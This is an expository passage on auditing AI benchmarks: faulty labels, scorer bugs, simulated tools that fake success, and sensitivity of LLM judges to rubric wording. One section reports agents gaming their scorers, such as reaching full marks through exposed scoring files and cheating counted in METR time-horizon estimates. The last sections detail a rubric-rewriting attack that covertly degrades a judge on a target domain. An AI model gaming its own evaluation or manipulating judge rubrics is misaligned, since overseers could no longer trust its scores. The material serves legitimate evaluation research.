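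Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the test labels are probably wrong or impossible to compute. This looks too high for a minimum, because the physicians supported the original answer in a fifth of the cases they saw. If that held for all 286 disputed cases, about 22% of the test set would be faulty. But the 160 cases that Gemini never settled may contain many more errors. An earlier clinician review by Wang and colleagues (2025) recommended removing only 10.3% of the cases and treated the other original labels as valid.

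Some of the disputed cases probably have no single right answer. The notes may cover weeks of a patient's care when the question doesn't specify which day's score to calculate. To convert high doses of methadone to a morphine equivalent, older US guidance multiplies the dose by 12 and current guidance by 4.7.

Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, traced answers back to written rules in nine benchmarks that test decisions under a policy. In one of them, RuleArena Tax, models calculate how much tax someone owes. In one case, the tax form requires subtracting one line from another and entering zero if the result is negative. The subtraction is 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090, so the correct entry is zero, but the program that produced the reference answers kept the negative number and calculated a refund of $387. A model that follows the form answers that the person owes $703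 and is marked wrong. Correcting the program to enter zero changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

A reader can check a correction like this with the form and a calculator, without relying on a model's opinion. Xiao and Cai ran an even simpler test on PolicyGuardBench, where a system reads a policy and a summary of an agent's actions and decides whether the agent broke the policy. Among the 11,545 records in one version of the test split, they found 60 groups with identical inputs but opposite labels. Any system that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 of these labels. The test doesn't show which label in a group is right, and it can't find errors in inputs that occur only once.

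A correct final answer can also hide a faulty calculation. In DeonticBench, another of the nine, a reference program should allow $2,000 for a taxpayer and $2,000 for her father. It instead leaves out the taxpayer and counts the father twice, which still gives the correct total of $4,000. The same program may give a wrong total for a family with two dependants.

Xiao and Cai selected benchmarks with open inputs, code or scorers. They often report single cases, which they say are not estimates of how common errors are. They discarded one suspected error as a false alarm after reading the source document. Their audit covers scorers as well as reference answers, and the largest effect on scores they measured came from a scorer.

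### Benchmarks built from questions that models fail

Builders who keep only the items that models get wrong tend to collect mislabeled items, as the ImageNet results in the previous section showed. Guo also checked how many wrong labels remained in two finished benchmarks after their builders had cleaned them.

ImageNet-Hard contains 10,980 images that CLIP, an image-and-text model, could not classify in any of 324 crops. Its builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. About half of the images come from ImageNet, and Guo checked their labels against later human annotations. For 32% of the 5,464 images with a clear verdict, none of the answers ImageNet-Hard accepts was correct.

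ImageNet-A was built with a similar filter, but one annotator, who marked 60 images as unclear, found wrong labels in only 10% of the other 140. That is no worse than ImageNet as a whole. After the filtering, people selected clear pictures of single objects, which may explain why so few labels were wrong.

Guo also gave images from both benchmarks to two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong when both rejected it. In a sample of ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet images, they rejected 17% of the labels, although the human relabelling put the share of wrong labels at 32%. On ImageNet-A, they caught only one of the roughly 14 wrong labels that the annotator had found. In both cases, an audit by models alone would have underestimated the number of wrong labels.

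Human auditors' standards also vary. The 11.1% error rate for ImageNet comes from one of two independent relabellings. The other gave a rate of 15.7%, and the two agree on only 86% of the images about whether the original label is right.

In text benchmarks, too, errors are concentrated among the items that models fail. In Land and Bikel's data, every generative model (every model except the reward models) rejected the reference answer on 27 items. The two researchers read all 27 and judged that 22 had wrong reference answers and five were subjective, which leaves none that was simply hard.

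Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, also includes only questions that the leading models of the time failed. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions with a literature-search agent and human reviewers, and estimated that published research contradicted 29% of the answers. Experts recruited by the benchmark's own team later reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health, and disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Both figures cover fields that had already drawn suspicion, so neither gives an error rate for the whole exam.

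Even specialists can take a long time to verify an answer at this level, so errors may survive for years. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, published a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. An error in a problem isn't necessarily a wrong answer, so the 42% can't be compared directly with the rates above.

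Errors in the reference answers explain only part of why these benchmarks are hard. Guo selected 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong. For 444 of them, both human relabellings agree that the image shows its labelled object and nothing else from ImageNet's list. Other models scored 22% on all 5,735 images and still only 44% on those 444.

### How an error spreads from one dataset to another

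Builders often make new benchmarks from old ones because expert labelling is expensive. Land and Bikel traced one wrong answer through three datasets. It began as a correct one, in a calculus problem from SciBench, a collection of university-level science problems. A hawk flying 180 metres above the ground drops its prey, which falls along the curve y = 180 − x²/45. The task is to find the length of the path. The prey lands at x = 90, so the length is

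L = ∫₀⁹⁰ √(1 + 4x²/2025) dx ≈ 209.1 metres

and SciBench gives this answer.

MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, turned the problem into a question with ten options, using a language model to write wrong ones. In the process, the reference answer changed to option B, 198.7 metres. The correct value is still listed as option F.

JudgeBench, which tests judges, then took the question from MMLU-Pro and paired two GPT-4o responses, one that matched the reference answer and one that did not. The "correct" response gives 198.7 metres and the "incorrect" one gives 202.7. Both set up the right integral and then guess its value. A judge that works out the integral finds that both answers are wrong, but gets credit only for preferring 198.7. JudgeBench ran an automatic check and a second check by a model, but these compared the responses with the reference answer and assumed the reference answer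 was correct.

The mistake in a test of science knowledge thus carried over into a test of judges. A developer might use that test to choose the judge for a different evaluation.

Copying can also multiply an error. RM-Bench's builders wrote several versions of each response in different styles, so one bad original can produce up to nine faulty pairs. In a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, one question is how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The correct answer is 240, but the original reference answer was 150. The builders of the new version took its wrong options from models' mistakes, so 240 isn't among the choices.

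Reference answers can spread errors within a benchmark. OpenExempt tests whether models can work out how much of a debtor's property is protected from creditors, and its later tasks include the reference answers to earlier steps as solved work. In one record, the supplied step protects at most $4,450 of an $8,200 car under a rule, while the final reference answer protects the whole car under the same rule. Xiao and Cai found such conflicts in 33 of 100 records. They don't claim to know which figure is legally right, but a model that relies on the supplied step can't reach the final reference answer.

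Corrections to a benchmark can be slow to reach its users. MedCalc-Bench's builders began to publish revised versions in November 2025. Two months later, Anthropic reported MedCalc-Bench scores when it launched Claude for Healthcare. Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce those scores, and their results suggest that Anthropic used the original labels.

Errors also reach models through training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, one on MedCalc-Bench's original training labels and one on recomputed labels. The copy trained on the original labels reached 38.4% accuracy against the physicians' 50 answers, and the copy trained on recomputed labels reached 51.9%. Land and Bikel found signs that the same thing may have happened to Skywork-Reward V2, a highly ranked reward model. On preference items that their method had flagged, it agreed with the suspect reference answer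 78% of the time, compared with 38% for comparable models. It may have seen the benchmark data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which without the training data.

### What correction does to scores and rankings

Correcting the reference answers can change scores a great deal. On the 887 MedCalc-Bench cases with new answers, four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% with the original labels, and 16 to 23 points higher with the corrected ones. Part of that gain may be undeserved, because most of the new answers come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model that misreads a scoring rule the same way Gemini does is marked correct. The gains also differed between models by about as much as the original scores did, so the models' ranking could change.

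The method of correction also affects how much scores change. Guo rescored ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet images in two ways. When he expanded the list of accepted answers to include the objects annotators had found, the best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, but this method still gives credit for wrong original labels. When he accepted only objects that are in the picture, and dropped pictures with none, the best model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it gained credit for some answers but lost credit for others that had matched a wrong label.

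Rankings moved much less. Under the stricter scoring, models in the top ten moved by at most two places. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.93. In HH-RLHF, Song and colleagues trained the same model on four versions of the training data, the original and three cleaned ones. Flipping or removing the suspect test labels raised every version's score by about a point or less and left their order unchanged:

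| Training data | Accuracy, original test labels | Accuracy, repaired test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.45% | 69.18% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.76% | 69.57% |
| All flagged comparisons deleted | 68.79% | 69.71% |
| Confirmed errors flipped or deleted | 68.96% | 69.77% |

The older audits give more reason for concern. Gema and colleagues found enough errors in MMLU to change the ranking of language models. In Northcutt and colleagues' best-known example of a reversal, the small network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet if mislabelled images became 6% more common. In RuleArena Tax, correcting 27 answers narrowed the gap between models.

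These results fit the formulas in the previous section, under which errors change the ranking of systems only if they affect some systems more than others and the systems' scores are close to begin with. A benchmark can therefore have many wrong answers and still rank models fairly well. But it is much less useful for deciding whether a model is good enough to read patients' notes, because that decision depends on the score itself.

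## Audits of scoring code in agent benchmarks

Scoring code can misjudge an agent's output even when the reference answer is correct. Agents' work is harder to score than exam answers because a software patch, a folder of files or a changed database can each be right in several ways. Auditors have found scorers that pass bad work or fail good work, and some benchmarks have both faults. Most of the faults look like oversights by the people who wrote the code. The exception is when an agent finds and exploits a weakness in its own scorer.

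### How scorers decide that an agent has succeeded

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. SWE-bench gives an agent bug reports from Python projects, asks it to write a patch for each, and runs the project's unit tests on the patched code. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a report asking for a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The only test had values missing from both. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from each input separately and stopped with an error if the lengths then differed. This was a false acceptance, because the patch passed the test but would fail when only x had missing values.

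A string match looks for the expected text in the agent's answer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that WebArena's version ignores whatever else the answer contains, so it gives credit to replies padded with irrelevant material. Strict matching tends to reject correct answers instead. An earlier analysis they cite found that unstated assumptions about answer format had lowered scores by 5.3%.

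Test programs write their results to a log, which the harness reads with a parser. SWE-bench's original parser could not handle two-line log entries. In one task from Django, a web framework, it read the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test, so the harness had no correct record of whether the real test passed. Errors like this led the harness to accept incorrect patches.

Other scorers inspect the state the agent leaves behind, such as the final contents of a database or the page open on the screen. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, compares the final database with the expected one. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found a few tasks whose writers had overlooked a legitimate way to help the customer. The benchmark's natural-language checks accepted this alternative, but its database comparison allowed no changes and so falsely rejected it.

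### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned such faults into a list of checks, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, after studying 17 benchmarks that leading AI developers use or that won awards at conferences. The checklist separates two conditions. *Task validity* holds if an agent can complete the task exactly when it has the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* holds if the scorer reports success exactly when the agent has completed the task. Of the ten benchmarks assessed in detail, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. All ten had gaps in their reporting of results. These counts include any benchmark with at least one problem, so they don't show how many tasks were affected.

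The checklist's best-known case is an agent that passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks by returning empty responses, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. Some requests in τ-bench are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. The expected database for these tasks is therefore unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes all of them. In the retail tasks, where only 6% of requests are impossible, the same approach scores much lower.

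Zhu and colleagues describe this as a failure of task validity in one place and list it under the outcome checks in another. Both readings are reasonable, because the tasks are too easy to pass by accident and the scorer doesn't distinguish a refusal from no response. Their estimate that the flaw inflates performance by 38% applies to the agent that does nothing. A working agent that correctly refuses these requests deserves credit, but the final database doesn't show how many of its passes are correct refusals.

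In OSWorld's desktop tasks, scoring errors instead make agents' scores too low. Many of its scorers look up elements of live web pages by their position or label in the page's code. The websites changed after the benchmark's release, and 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section stopped working. Zhu and colleagues put the resulting loss for UI-TARS, then the strongest open-source agent on OSWorld, at 28 percentage points. That figure is safer to treat as an upper limit, because 13 out of 46 is 28%, and the loss is that large only if the agent would have solved all 13 broken tasks.

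The other estimates vary widely. WebArena inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2% because it matched answers loosely and used a judge that accepts an empty reply where the correct answer is "N/A". KernelBench, which tests code written for graphics processors, checked each program on random numbers but never varied the size or memory layout of the data. This overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications, the scorer counted one type of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the database had not run it. This error inflated performance by 32.5%, and the benchmark's developers found it by applying the checklist.

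For *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), the successor to OSWorld, XLANG Lab and its collaborators replaced live websites with 31 copies that they host themselves, so that changes to the pages no longer affect scoring. The 108 tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints each. A coding agent writes tests for the scoring rules, two people complete each task by hand, and several leading agents then attempt it, which reveals solutions the task's author hadn't thought of. The team looks for undeserved credit and for harmless differences in format that make a correct solution lose points. For example, a scorer that checks only the stops on a walking route would give undeserved credit to a driving route. When the team can't define the acceptable outputs well enough, they tighten the instructions or drop the task.

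### Two audits of SWE-bench from opposite ends

Yu and colleagues looked for wrong patches that SWE-bench had passed in two of its subsets, SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks). OpenAI selected the Verified tasks after 93 professional programmers had checked the bug reports and tests.

For each task, GPT-4o read the bug report, the existing tests and parts of the code, then wrote additional tests. Yu and colleagues ran these on the agents' patches and on the patch written by the project's own developers. When an agent's patch behaved differently from the developers' patch, two of the researchers read both and decided whether the original tests had been too weak. The team also repaired the log parser and rescored the patches.

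| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with inadequate tests | 23 of 300 (7.7%) | 26 of 500 (5.2%) |
| Tasks with wrongly recorded test names | 164 | 271 |
| Wrong patches that had passed, from both causes | 176 | 169 |
| Agents whose rank changed | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

More than half the tasks in each subset had parser errors, but most of these errors were harmless. In Verified, the parser caused 79 wrong passes across all 45 agents. Weak tests and parser errors together caused an average of fewer than four wrong passes per agent, and removing these lowers the average score by about 0.75 percentage points. A quarter of the ranks still changed because the agents' scores were so close. Amazon's agent had led with 55.0%, followed by devlo with 54.2%, but they tied at 53.6% after Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo lost three. More ranks changed in Lite, though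 no agent there moved more than three places.

This method can't find false rejections, since it starts from patches that passed. It also covers only tasks that at least one agent passed, which excluded about a quarter of Lite and almost a fifth of Verified.

OpenAI's audit of February 2026 examined 138 tasks from Verified that models often failed, and reported that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that models often failed. If OpenAI's judgments are right, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty, plus any among the 362 it left out. Even 16% is three times the share of tasks that Yu and colleagues found to have inadequate tests. The 93 programmers had looked for tests that would reject correct solutions, but evidently missed many.

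OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and it stopped using the benchmark. In July 2026, it estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer programming tasks, are also flawed. No one has independently checked that estimate, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in tests that don't lower its own models' scores.

### An automated audit of 168 benchmarks

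Manual audits cover only a few benchmarks at a time. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi et al., 2026) therefore uses an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7. The agent reads each task's instructions, software environment, and scoring code or reference answer, and must name the file behind each issue it reports. Across 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, it reported a major issue, defined as one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%.

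The 25.7% covers much more than scoring code. In mathematics benchmarks, for example, about two thirds of the issues were in the instructions. Grading faults made up 51% of the issues in safety benchmarks and 57% in retrieval benchmarks, where many graders are judges or lists of criteria. Major issues affected 14.1% of tasks in coding benchmarks and just over 40% in medical and safety benchmarks.

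Human reviewers then checked 56 of the major findings, all from 12 prominent benchmarks. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the 73% rate held for all major findings, the share of tasks with a major issue would be closer to 19%, not counting any the auditor missed. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had separately fixed 21 problems. The auditor, running on an older Claude model, fully identified 14 of them, partly identified three and missed four.

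Wang and colleagues measured how removing the faulty tasks changes scores, using a second mode in which the auditor also reads records of agents' attempts and the test results. Removing these tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the order of some models. On DABstep, a data-analysis benchmark, scores rose by about 12.8 percentage points.

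A rise like this is weak evidence that the auditor was right, since removing any group of tasks that models tend to fail has the same effect. An auditor that sees the failures might also attribute them to the task, but Wang and colleagues tested for this and report that agents' failures don't explain the additional findings. The manual review, which confirmed 23 of 25 major findings sampled from SWE-bench Verified, is more convincing. If the findings are right, the faults in these benchmarks lowered agents' scores more than they raised them. The auditor also flagged both tasks that OpenAI singled out when it retired SWE-bench Verified, without having read OpenAI's post, but two tasks are a very small sample.

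### Tools that report work they haven't done

A scorer may apply its rule correctly and still give the wrong result because the simulated tools don't work as described. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) treat each tool's description as a contract. If the description says that a tool cancels a booking, a successful call should leave the booking cancelled. They write these requirements as rules that a program can check, call the tool on a fresh copy of the environment, and compare the records before and after. A person then confirms any violation in the source code.

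Bellibatlu and colleagues confirmed seven defects in 34 record-changing tools across four benchmarks. One defect is in tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in a tool that adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. The tool's description requires the line to be active, but someone had disabled the code that checks this. When the researchers called the tool on a suspended line, it added 40 gigabytes and billed the customer $80. They then built 1,120 runs in which an agent makes this mistake. The benchmark's scorer rewarded the mistake in every run and gave a failing score to the repaired tool, which rejects the request.

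None of tau2-bench's own reference solutions uses the tool in this way, so the defect may never have changed a published score. A simplification in MedAgentBench, a simulated patient-record system, affects the meaning of every score on its write tasks. When an agent asks to change a record, the benchmark replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully" but contains no code that makes the change. Its developers chose this design and described it in their paper, but they don't tell the agent. The scorer grades the request the agent sent and relies on the message as evidence that the change took place. The score is still a useful measure of whether agents can write a correct request, but it can't show whether they would notice a failed update, because no record ever updates.

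The count of seven is probably too low for these 34 tools. The checker missed most of the defects planted in trials, and it could not test 96 of the 180 rules on tau2-bench. Each rule also depends on how its author interpreted the tool's description.

### Successes that break procedure

A check of the final state does not cover how the agent reached it. If a customer is owed a refund, an agent that issues it without verifying the customer's identity leaves the database in the same state as an agent that verifies identity and issues the refund.

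Cao and colleagues at the travel-technology company Amadeus measured how often τ-bench passes runs of this sort. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each retail and airline task. GPT-5 then read each conversation along with the policy and judged whether the agent acted within the policy, described the policy correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected what the customer wanted, and answered the customer's questions. A success counted only if it passed all six checks.

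| Model | Retail, τ-bench score | Retail, all six points required | Airline, τ-bench score | Airline, all six points required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed on at least one criterion, depending on the model and the type of task. In retail, Mistral went from 7 points ahead of Kimi to 11 points behind. The pass-rate formula predicts this kind of reversal when false acceptances differ between systems.

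The 78% includes successes in which the agent said something wrong but did nothing forbidden, because the six points cover both what the agent said and what it did, and one slip in a long conversation is enough to fail. In the airline tasks, actions against policy made up 35% of the violations for GPT-5, 30% for Kimi and 24% for Mistral. Most of the rest were false statements, such as an invented rule or a wrong refund amount. A customer who is told the wrong refund amount has reason to complain, but τ-bench's database check was not designed to catch that error. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their test treats every violation as equally serious.

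The researchers read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had rejected and agreed with it in 94% to 95% of cases, but they didn't review all the successes it had accepted. GPT-5 also graded its own conversations, so if it misses some of its own errors, its lead in the table is too large.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) applied stricter requirements to passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. They reran the benchmark's own grader on the saved output, traced the values in the answer to see whether the agent had computed them, compared the agent's final claim with what had happened, and repeated each task five times. Of 84 recorded passes, 19 met all four requirements. Some of the others received a zero when they reran the grader on the same output, which suggests a fault in the grading process rather than in the agent.

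The remaining 65 passes aren't all false. A pass also fails the first requirement if the grader can't be rerun offline, and it fails the last if the agent succeeds on only some attempts, which may accurately reflect an unreliable agent. On Terminal-Bench, where 76 of 180 passes met all four requirements, this inconsistency was the main reason the other passes didn't.

### When the tested agent games the scorer

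The errors so far would occur even if no agent looked for them. An agent that does look can gain far more. Zhu and colleagues showed that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, left its scoring files open to the agent, which could reach 100% without completing a single job. (How well isolation prevents this is a separate question.)

Shao and colleagues looked for such gains in 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks. They found evidence that agents had shortcuts available and used them in 67.0% of runs on the Frontier Science benchmark and 66.7% of tasks on the AutoLab benchmark. A judge made the first assessment of what each agent had done. The researchers could compare scores with and without the shortcut for only some runs, so the gaps they found, from 0.45 to 1.00, don't describe a typical case. A gap of 1.00 means the agent's whole score came from the shortcut.

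A benchmark result can depend more on how evaluators count detected cheating than on anything else. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model had cheated: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. METR does not regard the figures as robust.

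An evaluator can reasonably count a cheated attempt as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success. Counting it as a failure reflects that the model didn't do the task it was given, but may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Leaving it out avoids guessing, but skews the remaining tasks toward easier ones if models cheat more on hard tasks. Counting it as a success measures what the model can get the scorer to accept. To measure what the model can do without the shortcut, the evaluator has to remove it and rerun the task.

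None of these audits reports that a person tampered with a scorer to favour a product.

### Scorers inside companies

Companies write their own scorers for the same jobs, and these private scorers can have the same faults. Suppose 150 of the retailer's 500 test cases call for no refund, and the scorer only compares the final database with the expected one. An agent that never replies would score 30%. A new version that stalls more often would gain points on those 150 cases and lose points on the others, but the total would show only the net effect. Running a do-nothing agent on all 500 cases would be an easy way to reveal the problem.

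The retailer's test copy of the refund tool could also fail the way MedAgentBench's does, by replying that it has issued a refund without recording one. A scorer that reads the database would then fail every agent that correctly issues a refund, while one that reads the tool's replies would pass them. People would probably notice the first error quickly because the scores would be so low, but the second could last for years.

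Auditors of private scorers also lack some of the material that made the public audits possible. Yu and colleagues had patches from dozens of independent agents and looked for problems where those patches disagreed with the developers' solution. Bellibatlu and colleagues read open source code, and the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 publish their corrections. A company usually tests a few versions of one agent, which tend to solve a task in similar ways, so an overly narrow test may not reject a correct solution until the company switches to another model.

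A second grader would help, but published research often lacks a proper comparison between graders. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Caban chose the papers to cover particular kinds of failure, so the share may differ in other papers.

All the audits described here examined public benchmarks, so their error rates can't be assumed to hold for company scorers. A company knows its own refund rules better than a benchmark's author knows the rules of an invented airline, and it can check a small set of cases thoroughly. But it has no outside developers complaining about lost points. Companies that test coding agents, at least, can afford the first step, which is generating extra tests. Yu and colleagues spent an average of $1.60 per task on model fees for this, or about $800 for 500 tasks, although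 they also needed 300 hours of computing and had to review the suspicious cases by hand.

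## Experiments on metrics defined in natural language

Changing a few words in a judge's rubric can alter its verdicts without leaving anything that looks like a bug, whereas an auditor can run scoring code and find the faulty line. Researchers have measured how much verdicts change when someone rewords a judge's instructions innocently and when someone rewrites the rubric maliciously.

### How a rubric steers a judge, and why teams keep rewriting it

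A rubric defines which features of an output the judge should consider and which matter more. Most outputs are good in some ways and bad in others. For example, one reply to a late refund request may explain the policy at length, while another is brief but doesn't mention the supervisor. The judge's choice between them depends on how the rubric ranks completeness against brevity. If the rubric mentions neither, the choice depends on whatever preference the judge model learned in training.

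Few teams can write down the right ranking in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build graders for a model that extracts named entities from tweets. The practitioners developed the criteria they needed for grading as they graded, and Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift*. Two participants first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most entities were proper nouns. Participants also interpreted the same rule differently. Given a ban on hashtags, one wanted the model to extract nothing from "#Nike", while another wanted it to extract "Nike".

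The study was small and is now old, but its explanation doesn't depend on which model was used. Revising a rubric after reading real outputs is sensible and routine, so a harmful edit wouldn't stand out. Criteria drift can also distort scores without any bad intent. If a team loosens "all" to "most" in a criterion between two releases, the second release scores higher even if the system hasn't changed. Old labels may not match the current criterion either. One participant admitted to failing outputs to stay consistent with earlier grades, not because the outputs seemed bad.

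### Rewording that isn't meant to change anything

Judges also react to edits that should make no difference. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two instructions intended to ask the same question. One version might ask whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate". Since a judge can disagree with itself even on identical input, they also sent each instruction twice and took the difference:

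cost of rewording = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two identical runs

| Task | Average cost, in percentage points of agreement |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | −5.7 |
| Pick the better of two responses | −4.5 |
| Pick the more relevant of two passages | −3.4 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat an effect below 2 points as too small to matter in practice. Models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, and once the analysis accounts for this, only the first two effects are clearly above that threshold. Much of the effect for coherence comes from its five-point scale, which gives a verdict more ways to change. Collapsing the ratings into high and low reduces the effect to 7.4 points.

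The subtraction can understate the effect of rewording for a judge that often contradicts itself on identical input, because such a judge has little agreement left to lose. The averages therefore leave out any judge that agreed with itself less than 90% of the time on the task. They also depend on the paired instructions asking for the same judgement, which no independent reviewer confirmed for this release. Bellibatlu and colleagues had to withdraw an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one of its instructions accidentally reversed the meaning of the answers and so inflated the disagreement of every judge.

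In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) compared judge models with human annotators. They took published judge prompts, had a language model write four rewordings of each, and ran all five versions on five judge models. Ten hired annotators graded a sample from the same rewordings. The annotators' agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.80. The judge models reached 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same, but across wordings they averaged 0.40 in the main results table, though the paper gives 0.24 elsewhere.

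Whether this changes a ranking depends on the task. When four models answered questions from SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension dataset, their rank positions changed in 43.3% of the comparisons between prompts, and one model placed anywhere from first to fourth. On one dialogue task, no positions changed. Judges were less consistent on open-ended ratings, such as those for the dialogue task, than on correctness, so inconsistency alone can't explain the difference. The more likely reason is that the four models were nearly tied on SQuAD and further apart on dialogue. With only 100 samples per task, some of the changes may also be due to chance.

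The judges' correlation with human scores barely changed. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the best wording raised it by at most 0.02 over the standard wording. Individual verdicts changed considerably, but the changes largely cancelled out in the average. A team that validates its judge by average agreement with people would therefore miss them.

### Rubric-induced preference drift

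Someone who deliberately edits a rubric can try to keep that average steady while pushing the judge in one direction on other material. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, call the result *rubric-induced preference drift*. They study a common setup in which a team checks a rubric against human labels on a benchmark, then uses the judge on a *target domain*, a different kind of material for which the team has no labels.

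The judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. Let Agr(R, D) be the share of pairs in dataset D on which the judge, using rubric R, picks the answer that people preferred. Replacing R with an edited rubric R′ causes drift if both of these hold:

Agr(R′, target) < Agr(R, target) − τ

Agr(R′, benchmark) ≥ Agr(R, benchmark) − ε

The definition requires the judge's accuracy to fall by more than a margin τ on the target domain while staying within a small tolerance ε of its original value on the benchmark. Neither condition refers to intent, so an honest edit can meet both. Because τ only has to be positive, even a trivial loss can qualify, and the experiments have to show how large the losses get.

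The attacker can edit the rubric but has no access to the judge's parameters, the questions or the answers. The attack also requires labelled pairs from both domains. Ding and colleagues used 1,000 pairs from each domain to search for a rubric and another 1,000 from each to choose the final one.

The search starts with 12 rewritten rubrics and runs for four rounds. In each round, the judge applies every candidate rubric to a random fifth of the search pairs. The search discards candidates that score more than five points below the original rubric on the benchmark, then keeps up to ten of the rest, choosing those with the lowest accuracy on the target domain. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, then revises the rubrics that remain.

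The damage comes from the revision step. DeepSeek-V3 receives a list of the judge's supposed mistakes and instructions to fix the rubric so that they don't recur. The benchmark examples on the list are real mistakes, but the target examples are pairs that the judge got right, with the desired answer reversed. The prompt doesn't reveal this, so the model writes what looks like a genuine improvement. Ding and colleagues finally choose the candidate rubric with the lowest target accuracy among those that do at least as well as the original on fresh benchmark pairs.

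### What the altered rubrics did

Ding and colleagues ran the search with Qwen3-14B as the judge, on two tests of helpfulness and two of harmlessness, and measured the results on 1,000 unused pairs per domain:

| Benchmark → target domain | Benchmark accuracy, original → altered | Target accuracy, original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback → real-world questions | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% |
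| UltraFeedback → creative writing | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF → RMB | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% |
| HH-RLHF → PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% |

In the third row, a team checking only the benchmark would have seen a two-point improvement, even though the judge lost 27.9 points on the target domain and became little better than chance. This loss is far larger than the others. The largest loss on helpfulness was 9.5 points, and three further pairs of datasets gave losses of 1.6 to 3.9 points. Swapping the roles of the third row's datasets produced the 1.6-point loss, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which dataset the team validates on.

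Such a change can look reasonable, and many careful people would approve the helpfulness edit behind the first row. Under the original rubric, the judge considers depth, creativity and level of detail, among other things. Under the altered one, the judge mainly assesses how exactly an answer fulfils the explicit request, counts unrequested information as a fault, and prefers the shorter answer when two are close. Similarly, under the altered rubric for the third row, a bare refusal of a harmful request ranks above one that explains the danger or suggests a legal alternative.

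An independent language model compared each altered rubric with its original 30 times and preferred the altered one every time. Ding and colleagues conclude that the drift doesn't come from badly written rubrics. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because on helpfulness the model also preferred the random rewrites used as a baseline every time. The original helpfulness rubric is a single paragraph, and apparently the model prefers any longer, more structured text. No person reviewed the rubrics in this test.

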